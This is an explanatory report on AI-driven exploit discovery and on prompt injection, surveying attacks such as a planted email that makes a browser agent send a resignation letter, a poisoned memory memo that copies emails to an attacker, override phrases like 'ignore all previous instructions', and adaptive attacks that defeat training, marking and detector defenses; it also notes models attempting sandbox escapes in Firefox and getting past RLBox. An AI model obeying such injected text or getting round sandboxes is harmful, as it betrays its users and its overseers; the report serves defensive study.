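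W^X, by contrast, contains no secret, so a leak can't disable it. The Linux and Chrome exploits didn't have to break it because they reused existing code. The Safari attack changed data inside the browser to disable the rule that keeps one website from reading another's information, so it didn't need to run code of the attacker's choosing at all.

These October results are self-reported too. Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux* notes that no one has independently reproduced them, and Punto Informatico's *Claude ha hackerato Chrome, Safari e Android in pochi secondi* says that Anthropic does not explain how much its researchers contributed. The software makers' fixes are good evidence that the flaws were real, but no evidence that the model worked alone.

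### How cheap flaws have become

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026, reports the largest search so far. In mid-October, the company's agents examined about 7% of the Linux kernel's code, chosen because ordinary users could reach it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that the agents found 2,308 possible flaws in 12 hours and reproduced 1,724 of them. They then exploited 948 distinct flaws to gain root access on machines with a standard distribution's usual protections switched on.

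The table compares this run with two others. One is a smaller run on a version of kernelCTF, a hardened Linux kernel that Google offers researchers as a target. The other is a July run by GPT-5.6 Sol, which Enter.co's *OpenAI* describes. The last column shows the cost per exploit.

| Run | Root exploits | Model fees | Fees per exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, GPT-5.6 Sol | 166 | $513,690 | $3,095 |
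| October, unreleased model, standard Linux | 948 | $1,213,430 | $1,280 |
| Unreleased model, hardened kernel | 21 | $32,936 | $1,568 |

Two hacking contests have paid $20,000 and $70,000 for an exploit of this kind, or 16 and 55 times the October cost. That cost excludes the salaries of the people who built the system and reviewed its results, but even with a large allowance for them, it would still be far below the contest payments.

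The hardened kernel raised the fees per exploit by only about 23%. This comparison is rough, because the run was much smaller and may have found the easiest flaws first, but it suggests that the extra protections did not make exploitation prohibitively expensive. Google's program had accepted 26 previously unknown root exploits from all researchers in 2026. OpenAI's system produced 21 in 112 hours, though Google had not yet accepted any of them.

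The October run also produced 291 working demonstrations of information leaks. Even if the entire cost of the run is attributed to them, each leak cost about $4,200, so a local attacker with this system could find the extra flaw that KASLR requires at modest expense. In an early run that claimed 200 successes, human reviewers found that 20 exploits had reached root through an unknown flaw the agents weren't looking for, instead of the one assigned.

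OpenAI then added an independent check that each exploit used the right flaw. The company has a commercial interest in these numbers, and TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* says the report reads like "guerilla marketing" for an unnamed product. But Linux developers can test the reports they receive. According to daily.dev, the kernel's security list went from two or three reports a week to five to ten a day, and the maintainers confirmed that the reports had changed from AI-generated noise to legitimate ones.

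### Defenders with the same tools

When flaws take less effort to find, defenders benefit as well as attackers. Carlini and colleagues compare language models to fuzzers, tools that feed random inputs to a program. Fuzzers did help attackers find flaws faster, as some people had feared, but they later became a central part of how developers secure open-source software. The researchers expect language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run too, after a difficult transition.

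Mozilla's experience supports this. The Decoder's *Mozilla's agentic AI pipeline turns Claude Mythos Preview loose* reports that the company fixed 271 flaws Mythos Preview had found in Firefox 150. In April 2026 it fixed 423 security flaws in total, up from a previous record of 76 in March. According to Techzine's *As Mythos fixes Mozilla flaws, unauthorized access spells disaster*, Mozilla's view is that defenders can now win "decisively".

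In the same work, models repeatedly tried to escape the sandbox in Mozilla's browser through prototype pollution, in which a script alters a shared object whose properties other JavaScript objects inherit. Attackers had escaped this way before, but Mozilla had since changed the browser's design, and every attempt failed. The change removed the method itself, so the models couldn't get around it by finding another example of the same mistake. The models did, however, get past RLBox, an additional sandbox that Mozilla puts around third-party libraries.

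Fixing individual flaws strengthens a barrier slowly at first. If a kernel has 291 leaks and an attacker has a 5% chance of finding any given one, the attacker is almost certain to find at least one. If developers fix 90% of the leaks, 29 remain, and the chance is still 1 − 0.95²⁹, or 77%. With one leak left, it is 5%. Most of the benefit comes near the end, and only if new code doesn't add leaks as fast as developers remove them. Still, each fix brings a barrier like KASLR closer to working as intended. Mitigations that rely on friction lack this advantage, because fixing leaks doesn't make a tedious step slow down a machine.

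Speed may matter more than the final balance between attackers and defenders. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* argues that defenders may not keep pace, because attackers have stronger incentives and fewer obstacles to automating their work. OpenAI's system wrote a patch for each of the 948 flaws it found, but when the ten-day project ended, the main version of Linux had fixes for only 61, with another 43 in preparation. People must review each patch, and then each distribution must deliver it. OpenAI therefore advised assuming that a well-resourced attacker with an ordinary account on an unpatched machine effectively has root access, and recommended sandboxes and virtual machines to limit the damage.

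The Multipath TCP flaw shows the risk of that delay. Developers had fixed it in the main Linux code, but Protos' *Linux earns ‘worst bug in the history of the internet’ status* reports that Ubuntu users had to wait for their patches and that Amazon was still upgrading its systems after the disclosure. Attackers can also learn where a flaw is from its published fix. In April, Mythos Preview had needed less than a day to write a working kernel exploit from a flaw's public identifier and its fix.

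## How far prompt injection resembles memory corruption

A patch removes a memory error from every machine that installs it. Nobody has found a comparable patch for prompt injection, in which a language model treats text in untrusted content, such as an email or web page, as an instruction from its user or developer. Security researchers often compare prompt injection to a buffer overflow because both let an attacker supply data that the system acts on as a command. Some also use the history of memory corruption to predict that defenses against prompt injection will fail.

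### A malicious email, step by step

A language model receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. An agent is a program that runs a model in a loop and gives it tools, such as one for reading email. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in a family of open-source agents. The agent keeps a list of messages that begins with its standing instructions and the user's request, and passes the whole list to the model. When the model's output includes a tool call, the agent runs the tool, adds the result to the list and passes the whole list back to the model.

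OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that looks for weaknesses in the agent built into Atlas, the company's web browser. In one test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*, it planted a malicious email in a user's inbox. If Atlas uses the same kind of loop, the attack went like this:

1. The list contained OpenAI's instructions and the user's request for an out-of-office reply.
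2. The agent looked through the inbox, which added the text of the malicious email to the list.
3. That text told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.
4. The model predicted its next tokens from the whole list, and they made up a resignation letter and a request to send it.
5. The agent sent the letter from the user's account.

No memory error occurred at any step, so a browser written entirely in safe Rust could have sent the same letter. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* lists calendar invitations, shared documents and social media posts among the other places where an attacker can put such text.

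### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The email attack is an indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker has no access to the agent but writes something it will later read. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives another example in his NCSC article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter's software uses a model to score each CV against the job requirements, and one candidate hides a line in their CV instructing the model to approve it for interview.

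In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the application. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who told Microsoft's Bing chatbot to ignore its previous instructions and report what was written at the start of the document. The chatbot replied that its instructions were confidential, then began to quote them.

Jailbreaking means getting a model to break its own safety rules, such as a rule against helping with crimes. GPT-4o refused to tell Williams-King and colleagues which tools could be used to break into a car, but listed some when they asked in Japanese for an answer in English. Simon Willison, the programmer who popularized the name "prompt injection", complained that people were also using it for jailbreaking ("Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing", 2024). His definition, reproduced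 in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, requires an application that joins a developer's trusted text to someone else's untrusted text, which the car question did not involve.

Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections also harm different people. A jailbreaker is the model's own user, and any victim is usually somebody else. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim, and the attacker gains whatever access the user gave the agent. Only prompt injection depends on the model confusing trusted and untrusted text, so only it closely resembles an overflow. Much of the evidence that Williams-King and colleagues cite is about jailbreaks, so it supports their comparison less well.

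### The argument from memory corruption

The prediction that defenses will fail rests on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. A computer's memory holds instructions and data together, and so does a model's input.
2. In both systems, an attacker can supply data that then acts as instructions.
3. Attackers repeatedly bypassed defenses against memory corruption that left this arrangement in place.
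4. Therefore, attackers will also keep bypassing defenses that leave it in place in language models.

*LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) puts buffer overflows, SQL injection and prompt injection in the same family as an older flaw in telephone networks. The networks once carried control signals on the same line as the caller's voice, so people could control the network by whistling into the phone. Schneier explains that this ended in the 1980s, when a new standard moved the signals to a separate channel.

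Williams-King and colleagues argue from the history of memory corruption that a defender can't win an arms race without a clear boundary between code and data. In their words, "LLM inputs are also LLM commands". They add that new attacks are much easier to produce than new defenses, because an attack is only a piece of text that a blogger can write, while a defense usually takes further training. They therefore predict that attackers will keep winning until developers find more principled defenses.

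Their most striking example is the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions", which they say defeated the developer's instructions in OpenAI's models for 22 months, until July 2024. They cite an encyclopedia of Internet memes and a news report about OpenAI's countermeasure, which show when the trick became known and when OpenAI announced a response, but not how often the trick worked in between.

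Pirch and colleagues regard research on prompt-injection defenses as an attempt to build DEP for language models, but these defenses are, in their words, "not a robust enforcement boundary". DEP stops anything on a data page from executing, whatever the page contains, whereas a model that has learned to ignore suspicious text still has to classify each text as it comes. Pirch and colleagues conclude that an agent's developers should enforce the rules outside the model and treat it as an operating system treats a user, who may be careless or deceived.

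### Four agents under attack

To see how well existing agents do this, Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on four open-source agents. They restored each agent's virtual machine to a clean state before every test. A monitor in the operating system recorded whether the forbidden event, such as a change to a protected file, happened, so the result didn't depend on what the agent reported. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. The main tests used the same open-weight model, Qwen3.5, in all four agents.

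| Agent | Design | Succeeded | Failed | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a sandbox | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Nanobot | Small code base | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| IronClaw | Security as the main aim | 7 | 5 | 4 |

All four agents gave one user's private data to another and sent messages to strangers on request. IronClaw fell to seven of the 12 attacks that applied to it and Nanobot to seven of 15, so IronClaw did no better. Sandboxing helped where the developers had applied it thoroughly. NemoClaw's sandbox stopped four of the five attacks on the files and settings it was meant to protect, but the fifth extracted the agent's standing instructions.

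These totals make the study look like stronger evidence about prompt injection than it is. In 11 of the 16 attacks, the attacker messaged the agent directly and asked for something it should have refused. The attack most like the malicious email put a command in a file and had the agent read the file. It worked against every agent except IronClaw, but it failed when OpenClaw ran on any of the three other models tested, which were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5.

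With GPT-5.5, the number of successful attacks fell from 16 to five on OpenClaw, but only from seven to six on IronClaw. Pirch and colleagues say that their attacks target an agent's architecture and that the choice of model made little difference to many of them. That fits the IronClaw results, but the model clearly mattered on OpenClaw. The researchers did not rewrite the OpenClaw attacks to suit the new models, so a determined attacker might have been able to get some of the 11 that stopped working to succeed again.

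### What counts as an instruction

The first objection to the comparison is that a model lacks a processor's exact definition of an instruction. A processor's maker publishes a list of valid instructions, and the instruction pointer determines which bytes the processor treats as the next one. DEP relies on this by having the processor check a page's permissions when fetching an instruction from that page. A model has no fetch step at which to make such a check, because it uses all the text in its input, from every source, to predict the next token.

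CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency team, gives the example of someone who dictates the manual for a dictation system. The manual has to contain the words "delete last word", and the system has to type them instead of obeying them. The words alone don't show whether the speaker is dictating text or giving a command. A programmer could solve this by adding a button for commands, and developers of AI systems do something similar when they put markers around each part of a model's input. But the model has to learn what the markers mean, and it may rely more on other clues. Willison reports on research in which attacks were reworded to look less like the expected format, without changing what they would mean to a human reader. This cut their average success rate from 61% to 10%.

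Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) try to prove this in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The word "send" gets the same embedding in a developer's instructions and in an attacker's email. Across three models' vocabularies, 62% to 82% of the tokens in a collection of developers' instructions also appeared in ordinary users' messages.

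Suppose a perfect judge sees only the model's internal numbers for a piece of text and must guess whether the text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the judge's lowest possible error rate is

P = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two sets of numbers differ. It is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. With a TV of 0.9, even the perfect judge is wrong 5% of the time. An attacker can also choose text that falls in the overlap, which makes the error rate on attacks higher than on ordinary text.

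Some overlap is certain in the embeddings of single words. Deeper in the model, each token's numbers also reflect its position and the text before it, so they could in principle indicate its source. Pant and colleagues assume that some overlap remains there, and support this with measurements from a small Llama model, in which the two kinds of text were partly separate at every layer they tested. But they compared developers' instructions with ordinary chat messages, which differ in subject and style as well as source. A better test would use the same sentence as a developer's instruction and as a chat message.

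Instructions and data therefore do share one channel, in a stronger sense for models than for computers. A computer stores the two together, but its processor can distinguish them when it uses them. A model never has to treat a piece of text as one or the other.

### Documents that are supposed to give instructions

The email attack shows that data can act as instructions in a language model. The difficulty is that users often want it to. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, notes that an agent may have to learn how to use a service from its documentation, or follow links on a web page to finish a task. It argues that a rule against following any instruction found in data would be too restrictive for many such tasks.

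Suppose a user asks an agent to register them for a conference. The conference's web page has instructions to fill in a form and then confirm by email, and the agent should follow them. If an attacker adds an instruction to attach the registrant's latest bank statement, the agent should ignore it. All of these instructions come from the same untrusted page, and the attacker's differs only in that the user would not approve of it.

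Just-in-time compilers caused a similar problem for DEP, because a browser has to turn data from a web page into running code. Browser makers could treat the compiler as an exception and protect the rest of the program normally, but reading new instructions and acting on them is a large part of an agent's job. For control-flow integrity, a compiler can work out in advance where each jump in a program may go, but according to the same position paper, no equivalent policy exists for deciding which new instructions an agent may follow.

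A buffer overflow is a bug. No user wants a program to write past the end of a buffer, so a programmer can add the missing check without removing anything useful. A language model, however, is meant to follow text, and *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) quotes experts who call the risk "a feature not a bug". Data can act as instructions in both cases, but for different reasons, and defenders of language models have the harder task.

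Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not stop every attack. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice and the invoice contains a criminal's account number, the agent can send the money to the criminal while following only the user's instruction. This attack closely resembles a data-only attack on a program.

### The NCSC's case against the SQL comparison

David C argues that comparing prompt injection with SQL injection is dangerous, although Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection. SQL injection can be reliably fixed by sending the database its command and the user's text separately. Someone who expects prompt injection to work the same way will look for an equivalent fix, or buy a product that claims to be one. David C thinks there may never be one, because a model handles everything as tokens. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt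 Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the difference to SQL's grammar, which lets a program identify exactly which parts of a query are commands. English has no rule for separating commands from other text.

David C suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy", a long-standing term for a program with special privileges that an attacker tricks into using them on the attacker's behalf. For example, an attacker who cannot send messages from a user's account might email instructions that trick the user's agent into sending them. Programmers can normally fix a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He recommends reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks, and not using a model where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

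His reasoning partly covers memory corruption too. He groups buffer overflows with SQL injection as problems where the system processes data and instructions differently, so the right mitigation can enforce the difference. His example, Arm's memory tagging, is weak. He says it labels memory by purpose, but the tags tie a pointer to an object and don't distinguish code from data. DEP, which does, would have been a better example. His point still holds, and anyone who expects an equivalent of DEP for language models is making the mistake he warns about.

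The comparison with memory corruption is still less misleading than the one with SQL injection. It doesn't suggest that one change will solve the problem, since DEP and later defenses left C programs open to other attacks for decades. It also suggests using sandboxes and limited privileges, which are close to what David C recommends. It misleads mainly by implying an eventual cure. Memory-safe languages cure memory corruption, even if replacing old code takes decades. Pant and colleagues pair these languages with "semantically safe" ways of representing text, which they mark as an open problem. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) takes a cautious position between these views, accepting the NCSC's warning about mitigation and using the comparison with buffer overflows only to divide an attack into its parts.

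### What "bypassed" means

Attackers repeatedly got around defenses that left memory errors in place. Return-oriented programming got around DEP, information leaks defeated ASLR, and data-only attacks avoided control-flow integrity. Williams-King and colleagues write that decades of work on securing C and C++ "saw little success". That is too strong, because attackers exploited far fewer Microsoft flaws in 2015 than in 2010, and mitigations probably account for part of the drop. The premise is true only in the sense that attackers found ways around each defense.

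The memory defenses also differ in kind from most defenses against prompt injection. Pant and colleagues compare stack canaries and ASLR to a classifier, a program that examines text and estimates whether it is an attack. A canary will almost certainly catch an overflow that overwrites it, unless the attacker has learned the secret value. A classifier has no secret, and it sometimes misses an attack even when the attacker knows nothing about the classifier. Classifiers may therefore hold up less well than the record of memory mitigations suggests.

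### Models can learn to resist

Developers can train a model to refuse harmful instructions, whereas a processor runs any valid instruction from an executable page. OpenAI trained an update of Atlas directly on attacks like the resignation email, according to eWeek. Even Pant and colleagues, who argue that perfect prevention is impossible within a model, found that two small models refused the harmful request under all five injection techniques they tried. The attacks changed the wording and length of the answers but not the refusals. The ability to train models to refuse is the best objection to the conclusion that attackers will keep winning, because processors have never had an equivalent.

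Training is more limited than a bounds check, which applies one rule to every possible index, including those nobody has tested. A model learns from a finite number of examples, and an attacker can rephrase a request in endless ways. Pant and colleagues argue from this that training can't guarantee correct behavior on phrasings the model has never seen. In their proof, they then treat the lack of a guarantee as an actual failure, which doesn't follow, because a model might handle every unseen phrasing correctly even though nobody could be sure of it in advance.

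A defense's small failure rate matters more if the attacker can keep trying. If each malicious email has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, 100 emails give the attacker a 63% chance of at least one success. A wrong guess against ASLR usually crashes the program, which can alert the defender, whereas a failed injection may produce only a normal answer. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, which an attacker may cause while refining an attack, but an email that the model ignores won't cause any.

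The argument's first two premises are true, and the third is true only in its modest form. They don't establish the conclusion, because the past bypasses depended on details of processors and programs that have no counterpart in a model, and because models, unlike processors, can be trained to refuse instructions. They do support the narrower conclusion that as long as developers rely on the model to determine which text to follow, they can make attacks rarer but can't guarantee that none will work. OpenAI similarly compares prompt injection to scams and social engineering, and considers it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Banks limit what a single phone call can authorize even though people get better at spotting scams with experience.

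## Training, marking and filtering against prompt injection

Limits on what an agent may do matter less if its model rarely follows an attacker's instructions. Developers therefore train models to give some text priority over other text, mark untrusted text, and use detectors to catch attacks. These methods often stop known attacks, but they do much worse against an attacker who has studied the defense.

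### Training a model to rank its instructions

An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of a model's input. The developer's instructions usually come first, then the user's request, then tool results such as emails and web pages. The model learns the ranking by training on examples in which lower-ranked text contradicts higher-ranked text and the correct output follows the higher-ranked text. In the Atlas example, the correct output would be the out-of-office reply, not the resignation letter.

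*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* cites a test of GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model trained this way. Existing attacks, not adapted to the hierarchy, still scored 0.68 and 0.75 on two benchmarks, where 1 means complete success. Some newer models do better. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) told two OpenAI models not to act on email rules retrieved from memory, then attacked them with such a rule. GPT-5.1 followed the developer's instruction in all 50 runs, while GPT-4.1-mini followed the attacker's rule in all 50.

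StruQ, short for structured queries, adds a fixed format. A program puts the trusted instruction in one part of the input and the data in another, with reserved markers between them. The program deletes any copy of those markers from the data, so an attacker can't forge the boundary. The developers then train the model on examples in which the data contains a planted instruction and the correct answer ignores it. SecAlign instead trains the model on pairs of answers, one that follows the user and one that follows the planted instruction, so that it learns to prefer the first.

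Of these defenses, StruQ is the most like DEP, because it labels part of the input as data and the attacker can't remove the label. But unlike a processor with DEP, the model has only learned a strong tendency to ignore instructions in the data. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, got past StruQ in every case they tested, mostly with text that imitated a developer's instructions. The program could delete forged markers, but it had no way to filter out this text because it was ordinary English.

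### Marking untrusted text

Developers can also mark text without retraining the model by using spotlighting, which marks part of the input and explains the marks in the model's instructions. One version puts a special character between all the words of an untrusted document, so that every part is marked. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft uses spotlighting together with a detector called Prompt Shields. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model reads the request last.

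If the marker that ends the untrusted text is always the same, an attacker who knows it can put a copy in an email and follow it with a false instruction, which then appears to be outside the untrusted text. Some developers therefore choose a new random marker for each request. An attacker has a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of guessing a marker with 64 random bits.

Like ASLR and stack canaries, marking depends on a secret, but an attacker can often succeed without learning it. The secret marker keeps the attacker from forging the boundary of the marked text, but the model may still follow a false instruction inside that text.

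### Detectors

A detector is a separate classifier that examines a model's input or output and blocks anything it classifies as an attack. It resembles the signature scanner in antivirus software, which searches files for byte sequences from known malware. A detector is more flexible because it learns from examples and can recognize a reworded attack that no signature would match. But developers train it largely on known attacks, so an attacker can look for wording unlike any of them.

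A developer can't simply make a detector stricter. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains an attack, and a detector catches 99% of attacks but also flags 1% of harmless emails. Out of a million emails, it will catch 99 of the 100 attacks and block about 10,000 harmless messages. A stricter setting would block more harmless messages. Many successful attacks also look harmless out of context, such as a note that company policy requires deleting a temporary file after each calendar change.

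A detector's benchmark score may also hide this problem. Attention Tracker had a perfect AUC of 1.00 on standard benchmarks. AUC measures how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless texts, but a detector in use also needs a cutoff to separate the two. On another benchmark, Attention Tracker missed 69% of attacks, and it missed all of them after an attacker changed only the separators around the injected text.

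Some detectors use a secret test instead. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a hidden key while ignoring the text being checked. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably changed its behavior. This works much like a stack canary, except that an overflow that crosses a canary has to overwrite it, whereas injected text can redirect the model's later work and still let it repeat the key. Nasr and colleagues did this by having a model classify messages as spam when its assigned task was to judge their sentiment.

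MELON runs the agent twice. In the second run, it replaces the user's request with a harmless one to summarize the tool results. If both runs make the same tool call, the call probably came from injected text and not from the user's request. An attacker who knows about this check can write an instruction that applies only when the model isn't summarizing.

### Attacks adapted to the defense

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defenses, ten against prompt injections and two against jailbreaks. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had tested their defenses with fixed sets of attacks or with automated attacks not designed for the defense.

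All of the new attacks repeated a loop of proposing texts, scoring how well each worked, and using the best to write better ones. The researchers ran this loop in four ways. Gradient methods used the model's internal calculations to choose better words. Reinforcement learning trained an attacking model by rewarding its successes. In the search method, a language model rewrote the most promising earlier attempts. The fourth method was a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

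The table gives results for nine of the defenses against prompt injection, using the automated attacks.

| Defense | Method | Success of known attacks | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the request | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Training and a fixed format | Near zero | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 2% | 96% |
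| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detectors | – | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Detector | – | 71% |
| MELON | Second run | – | 95% |

For the tenth defense, Data Sentinel, the researchers measured the model's accuracy on the attacker's task, which was over 80%, about the same as with no defense. Attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time even when the attacker did not know how it worked.

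These rates are per test case, not per attempt, and an attack could try many texts on each case. The reinforcement-learning attack, for example, had 32 sessions of five tries per case, and only the best try in each session counted. The researchers also assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power, and they gave the search attack each detector's confidence score, which a real attacker might not see. They were testing whether a strong attacker could break the defenses, so their results show that none of these defenses is a barrier but don't measure how much friction each one adds.

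The adapted attacks also got past combinations of detectors. Two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 1% if their mistakes were independent, but an attack that gets past one detector by resembling routine company policy will probably get past another. Nasr and colleagues still considered detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

Nasr and colleagues also explained why training against a fixed set of attacks had failed. In earlier research on image classifiers, training gave meaningful protection only when a program kept generating new attacks against the current version of the model, and even then only against attacks of that kind. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a step in this direction, an automated attacker trained through self-play that OpenAI uses to make its models more robust. This approach avoids relying on old attacks, but it can cover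 only those the attacker finds. In one comparison by Nasr and colleagues, their search attack succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

### Six defenses against a poisoned memory

An attack doesn't have to adapt to a defense if the defense is in the wrong place. Leong tested agents that save facts for use in later sessions. The attack worked as follows:

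1. The attacker put documents in a company's files, including a false compliance memo that said to copy all outgoing emails to an auditor. The auditor's address belonged to the attacker.
2. A user asked the agent to look up the company's rules and save them, and the agent saved the false rule.
3. The agent handled two unrelated sessions, and its conversation history was empty at the start of each.
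4. A user asked it to draft a project update, and the agent sent a copy to the attacker.

Without a defense, the attack succeeded in 88.6% of 360 runs on nine open-weight models. Two filters on the user's messages left the rate at 88.9%, because the false rule arrived in a document, which those filters never examined. The ipset code in Linux had a similar flaw, because it checked an address before changing it. Two filters on retrieved documents examined the document but did not flag it, and the rate was again 88.9%. One was a classifier built from only 60 examples and the other was a small language model. Adding security rules to the agent's instructions reduced the rate to 77.8%, but the whole reduction came from one model whose results Leong could not reproduce.

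Leong had chosen models that were vulnerable in an earlier screening, so the 88.6% rate doesn't describe agents in general. The document filters also failed partly because of their size. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged the memo in all 50 trials and raised no false alarms in 50 trials on harmless documents. Leong tested them only on judging single documents, and always with the same memo, so a differently written attack might still get past them. A sixth defense reduced the rate to 11.1% by removing the agent's tool for recalling saved facts, which did not require recognizing the attack.

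### What developers report

Newer models resist known injections far better than early ones. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes an older benchmark on which about one in four attacks succeeded against an agent using GPT-4. System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models, now often give attack success rates for several attempts. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, which gives a success rate of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts.

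The security company Gray Swan built that test and, late in 2026, launched its own public tracker of model safety. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* describe the tracker. The table combines figures from the card and the tracker. Their tests may differ, so small differences between their figures mean little.

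| Model | Figure from | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's card | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's card | 5.5% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | Anthropic's card | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic's card | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker | 2.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gray Swan's tracker | 64.7% |
| Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan's tracker | 94.3% |

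Anthropic has an interest in how it compares with its rivals, but Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Gray Swan also has access to many human-written attacks. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports on a competition in which 464 people made over 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and no model withstood them all.

OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The 2.87% of indirect injections that succeeded can't be listed in the table beside Gray Swan's figures, because the success rate depends heavily on who wrote the attacks. According to VentureBeat's comparison of the developers' reports, OpenAI's system card for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, used the company's own test with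 known attacks.

A measured attack success rate of zero also needs careful interpretation. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack worked on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. Real attackers also don't choose their attacks at random. Heaton's *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (2026) reports that a commissioned test of Anthropic's coding agent recorded no successful attacks in 720 runs, and that a researcher's targeted attack then worked about 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample.

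An attack success rate of zero can also come from a task that gives the attack no opportunity. In Leong's tests, GPT-5.4 didn't send the attacker anything in any of 40 runs when the user asked only for a draft. When the user supplied the content and asked it to send the email, GPT-5.4 sent the attacker a copy in all 20 runs.

### Repeated attempts

PYMNTS describes a 1% success rate that Anthropic measured against an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability

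1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1% and k = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, the figure given earlier for 100 malicious emails. An attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one success.

The next table compares this formula with published results. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. VentureBeat gives the same figures but says they apply to coding environments, whereas The Decoder presents them as general benchmark results.

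| Model | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The published rates are all lower than the formula predicts, and the gap is largest after 100 attempts, probably because some cases are much harder to attack than others. If attacks work 10% of the time in one case out of ten and never in the other nine, the average success rate for one attempt is 1%. After 100 attempts, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded in the vulnerable case but still failed in the rest, so the overall rate is about 10% instead of the 63% the formula predicts.

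Repeating the same attack text may add almost no information beyond the first attempt. Leong set the open-weight models to choose the most likely next token every time. In nearly every combination of model and defense, the attack then worked in either all 40 runs or none of them.

Attackers who learn from failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts. When Nasr and colleagues attacked Data Sentinel, the attacking model failed at first, then found a few texts that partly worked and improved quickly. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, presents a benchmark in which an attacking model sees each response before it tries again. Its first try succeeded only 0% to 1% of the time, so a test that stopped there would have made the defenders look almost perfect.

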